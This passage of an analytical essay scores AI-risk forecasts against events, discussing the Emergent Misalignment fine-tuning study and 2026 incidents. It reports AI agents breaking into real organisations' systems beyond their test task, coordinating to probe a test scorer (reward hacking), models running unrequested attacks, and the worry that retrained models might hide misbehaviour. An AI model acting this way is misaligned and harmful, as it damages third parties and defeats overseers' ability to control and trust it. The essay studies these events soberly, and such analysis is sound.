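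Anthropic also wrote that learning about human values is much like learning about other subjects, and that larger models should find it easier. Soares says he made nearly the same forecast a year or so earlier. Anthropic took it as a reason for hope and Soares didn't, so later models' good answers to moral questions aren't evidence for one view over the other.

Anthropic hasn't announced which scenario the world is in. In September 2025, a play-money market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, put the chance of Anthropic naming an intermediate scenario by 2030 at 56%, an optimistic one at 11%, and a pessimistic one at 4%, with a 29% chance of no statement. Very few people had traded, so the figures mean little.

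### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In February 2025 Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, an experiment whose result few people on either side had predicted. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The training data contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave people.

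The retrained model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and the original never did. The rate was much lower on a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. In a comparison run, the training examples contained the same code, but the user explained that he needed insecure code for a class. The broad misbehaviour didn't appear, so the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code.

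Before releasing the paper, the researchers asked others to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted this outcome. He also thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good qualities were becoming entangled inside the model, so that training could change them as a group.

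His reading bears on the 2023 argument, in which Bensinger wrote that an AI which acquires half of human values is under no extra pressure to acquire the rest. In GPT-4o the parts do seem to be linked, which is some evidence against Bensinger, although he was discussing smarter-than-human AI and gave no probability. A less hopeful explanation is that the model learned from human writing which traits go together, and shifted towards playing the sort of character who would sabotage a user's code. If so, its good behaviour might also be only a role.

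On the prosaic side, Anthropic had written in 2023 that further training probably has "surprising unintended consequences", and had asked whether a bad behaviour could become part of a model's general idea of what an AI assistant is. This question anticipated the subject of the experiment but didn't forecast the result. A few months after the experiment, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that they could find internal patterns associated with the misbehaviour, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed it. For the prosaic side, this is a very good example of a fault that researchers can find and repair, but researchers had put the fault there themselves, in a model that wasn't trying to conceal it.

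### Agents outside their limits in 2026

The incidents of 2026 were less artificial. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

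Yudkowsky forecast in September 2021 that AIs would probably plot openly before they learned to hide it. This only partly fits what the agents did, because as far as METR could tell, they weren't trying to take over. They were pursuing a score, a danger that prosaic researchers had described much earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, named "reward hacking" as one of five research problems. An AI hacks its reward when it scores well in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, as when a cleaning robot covers its camera so that it won't see any mess.

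Neither side gave a probability for an incident like this by 2026, so it can't be used to score their forecasts, though both had reason to expect something of the kind. It counts most against anyone who took the good behaviour of chatbots in 2023 as a sign that AI would no longer follow instructions literally and ignore their intent. Models this capable very probably knew that OpenAI wouldn't want them to attack an outside company. If so, the failure looks more like indifference to OpenAI's wishes than misunderstanding of them. But their developers had given them hacking tasks, and some of the breaches may reflect confusion about which targets were real.

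The investigation also gives some support to a forecast by Gallabytes, a commenter in the 2023 discussion, that developers could force AI systems to "think out loud" in text that people can read, and that this would be competitive with other approaches and often better. Companies have since built reasoning models that work this way, and METR could examine the agents' reasoning to judge their motives. MIRI had been interested in the same idea since 2021, when it offered to pay for a collection of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them. The success of readable reasoning therefore counts in favour of both Gallabytes and MIRI, though Gallabytes expected much more from it than Bensinger did.

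The UK's AI Security Institute ran a more controlled test on GPT-6 Astra before its release. In simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and weaker model, did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

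The gap between the two models may reflect skill rather than aims, because the figures count completed attacks, and a weaker model might attempt just as many but fail at more of them. Two models are also too few to show a trend. The result is therefore weak evidence that better abilities don't bring better conduct. No published forecast from either camp seems to have given a rate, or even a direction, for this kind of test.

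In late September OpenAI went further and shelved the planned public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Nobody appears to have forecast this in advance either. A prosaic researcher can say that the method worked as it should, because testing found a fault before release and the company acted on it, while a pessimist can say that one of the best-funded laboratories still couldn't make its newest model stay within set limits after years of this work.

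Both descriptions are accurate, and both fit an intermediate scenario better than an optimistic one in which existing techniques are largely sufficient. What happens next may matter more. If OpenAI retrains the model and the new version stays within its limits in every test, the retraining could have fixed the problem, or the model could have learned to hide the behaviour, as Yudkowsky had warned. Better test scores couldn't distinguish the two, so OpenAI would need an independent way to find out why the behaviour had stopped.
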